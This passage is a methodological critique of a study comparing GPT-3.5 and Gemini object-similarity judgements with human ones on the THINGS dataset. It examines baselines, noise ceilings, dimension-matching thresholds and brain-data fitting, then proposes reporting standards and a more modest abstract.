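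A model's choices could be perfectly consistent, and its dimensions could predict every one of them, without the choices ever matching those people make. The paper's discussion nevertheless links Gemini's 85.9% to the benefits of combining images with text. This argument would be weak even without that problem, because text-only GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher share.

The obvious test of "same answers" is how often the models chose the same object as people did. Du and colleagues report this rate directly only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 2,171 triplets, and conclude that notable differences from people remain. Since Gemini and GPT-3.5 answered the same 4.7 million triplets as people, anyone could calculate their agreement with people from the published data. The chance level for that comparison would have to account for how often the human choice appears in each position.

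Du and colleagues tested whether each object's values on the 66 dimensions were closest to the average for its own category, using 1,112 objects in 18 categories. GPT-3.5's dimensions gave the right category for 83.4% of objects, Gemini's for 78.3% and the human ones for 87.1%. The first preprint gave chance as 5.56%, or one in 18, while the published version uses 1,000 shuffles and puts it at about 10%. The newer estimate is better because the categories differ in size, and all three scores are still far above it.

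For similarity structure, the researchers used 48 objects and corrected the correlation between a model and people for noise in both:

corrected r = r(model, people) / √(reliability of model × reliability of people).

They estimated each system's reliability by splitting its answers in half and correlating the two halves. The idea is sound, but the formula as written inflates the score because the numerator uses all the answers while the denominator uses halves, which are noisier. If the halves correlated at 0.90 for both systems, a perfect match would score about 1.05 instead of 1. The inflation is small in this example but grows with noisier data.

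### What fitting and selection could have added

One strength of the study is that its comparison on 48 objects uses each model's choices without fitting them to human data.

Matching the dimensions does involve a search, because the researchers compared each model dimension with all 66 human ones. They found that 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. They don't describe repeating the search with shuffled objects, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. With 1,854 objects, the best of 66 unrelated dimensions would typically correlate at about 0.05, or somewhat more if a few objects have extreme values.

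The larger problem is that the thresholds are low for calling dimensions "shared". Two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 have 16% of their variance in common. The paper also counts 38 dimensions as shared by both models and people, using a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to 4%.

Fitting matters most in the comparison with the brain. The researchers used brain recordings of four people looking at about 1,000 photographs of natural scenes, which neither model had judged. They trained a linear model to predict the 66 numbers from CLIP's representations of the THINGS photographs, then applied it to the scenes. They did the same for the human dimensions, so all three sets of estimates are transformations of the same CLIP features.

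With this method, Gemini's dimensions matched the similarity structure of brain activity about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. The first preprint had put GPT-3.5 at about 85% in the same type of analysis, so the figure appears to depend heavily on the details of the analysis. Du and colleagues included CLIP as a baseline, and Gemini's dimensions matched the brain data better than it did. This suggests that the dimensions pick out the CLIP features relevant to brain activity, but a cruder selection might do the same. A good control would be to run the same procedure on a table containing only the 18 categories. If that table scored as well as Gemini's dimensions, the brain data would show only that Gemini distinguishes broad categories.

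### Would a simpler model do as well?

Du and colleagues checked whether their method produces readable dimensions from random data. They gave each object a random list of 1,000 numbers, generated 4.7 million choices from these lists, and fitted dimensions to the choices. None of the dimensions they inspected had a recognisable theme. This is good evidence that the readable dimensions come from the models' choices.

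This control can't replace an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the models learned those dimensions. The researchers compared the models with a set of simple image filters, a sensible baseline for vision, but they describe no comparison with an untrained network or with a simple word-statistics model such as GloVe.

The lack of a word baseline is especially important for GPT-3.5. In the study of 67 words by Ogg and colleagues, GloVe matched human similarity ratings considerably better than GPT-3.5 did. The definitions given to GPT-3.5 also often come close to naming the category. For example, a wolf is defined as a canine mammal and cilantro as a herb. A program that only counted shared words might recover many of the 18 categories from these definitions. This could also explain why GPT-3.5 did better than Gemini on categories without being given any pictures.

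"Emerge naturally" is a claim about training, so it needs evidence from models at different stages of training. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) provide some in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, which compares 77 models with people on 128 THINGS objects. The models that developers had further trained to follow instructions were significantly closer to people. The resemblance may therefore depend partly on this later training, although models without it may simply be worse at following the task's instructions.

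The same study found that training on images as well as text had limited influence, which is a reason to doubt the emphasis on "multimodal" in Du and colleagues' title. This evidence is inconclusive because the models were tested on words without the pictures. The study's main score also allows the model's map of concepts to be rotated and rescaled to fit the human map. With 128 objects and 30 dimensions, two unrelated maps could score about 0.17 out of 1 after this fitting if their dimensions all varied equally.

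### Do the items allow disagreement?

Triplets drawn at random from THINGS mostly test broad distinctions. Du and colleagues mention that researchers could restrict the task to one category, such as animals or vehicles, but report only overall scores for agreement with people. A separate score for triplets within a category would show whether the models also share people's finer distinctions.

The paper does report several differences. People have dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that neither model has. In one example, people chose by colour while GPT-3.5 chose by whether the objects were protective. Preserving nearly all of the predictive accuracy took 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

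Newer results from the same group show how much the choice of score matters. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models with individual human choices. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model for images and text, matched 37% to 41% of the choices when they answered immediately and 52% to 55% when they reasoned first. On a scale where guessing is 0% and the ceiling of 68.74% is 100%, their scores rose from 11–23% to 54–62%. The prompt made a much larger difference than the size of the model, and Du and colleagues' earlier prompts asked for immediate answers.

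Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, matched 56.6% of individual choices, while its similarity table for the 48 objects correlated with the human table at 0.73. Each table entry averages over 46 third objects, so many mismatches on single triplets cancel out. This correlation is evidence that the model and people agree about average similarity, but much weaker evidence that they would make the same choice in a particular context.

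### How far the claim extends

Even a strong result on THINGS would cover only everyday objects. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people on abstract concepts. The models' answers correlated substantially more with each other than with people's. Agreement also varies between tasks. When Athreya and Malladi ranked 45 models on four visual tasks, the rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

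The word "human" raises a similar problem. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers treat benchmarks from narrow, typically Western populations as universal standards. The same objection applies to the THINGS judgements. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may limit how far their results generalise, but expect relative similarity judgements to vary little between groups. Testing this expectation would require judgements from other populations.

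### Matching the wording to the evidence

These problems would be easier to spot if papers stated which kind of agreement they claim and reported the matching controls:

| Claim | Baseline | Ceiling | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives the same answers as people | Best score possible without the content; kappa if some answers are much more common | Agreement between people, with the same target (an individual or the majority) as for the model | Bootstrap over items |
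| It makes the same errors | Error consistency, which corrects for both accuracies; CAPA if the wrong answers matter | Error consistency between people, and the maximum the accuracies allow | Interval based on about 1,000 trials per observer |
| It forms the same categories | Adjusted Rand index or adjusted mutual information, with random groupings that suit the clustering method; a word-statistics model | Agreement between separate groups of people | Resampled items and repeated clustering |
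| It has the same similarity structure | Shuffled items, kept within categories if the claim is about finer distinctions; an untrained model | Lower and upper noise ceilings | Bootstrap over items, not pairs |
| It has a feature for a concept | Best feature from the same search in a randomised network, and with shuffled labels | Agreement between people who label the concept | Interval on new items, and repeated training of the autoencoder |

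In every row, the baseline has to repeat whatever the researchers did to get the main score, including any search over layers or fitting to human data. Papers should also report the raw score, since readers may prefer a different correction, and the exact prompt if the model answers in words.

Du and colleagues make claims of several of these kinds at once. Their evidence is strongest for broad categories and overall similarity structure, and weakest for the idea that the models' concepts are human-like in general. A headline at the right strength might be: "Two AI models' judgements of everyday objects follow some of the same broad dimensions as people's." The abstract could then say:

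> Sixty-six interpretable dimensions predicted the odd-one-out choices of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 well above chance. Many of these dimensions correlated at least moderately with dimensions fitted to online workers' choices, especially for categories such as animals and food. Several human dimensions for colour and shape had no counterpart among the models' dimensions. We did not test whether untrained networks or simple word statistics would produce similar agreement.

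To justify the phrase "emerge naturally", the researchers would need to show that the agreement grows during training and exceeds what those simpler models achieve. A claim about human-like concepts of particular objects would also need triplets from within a single category, such as three kinds of bird.
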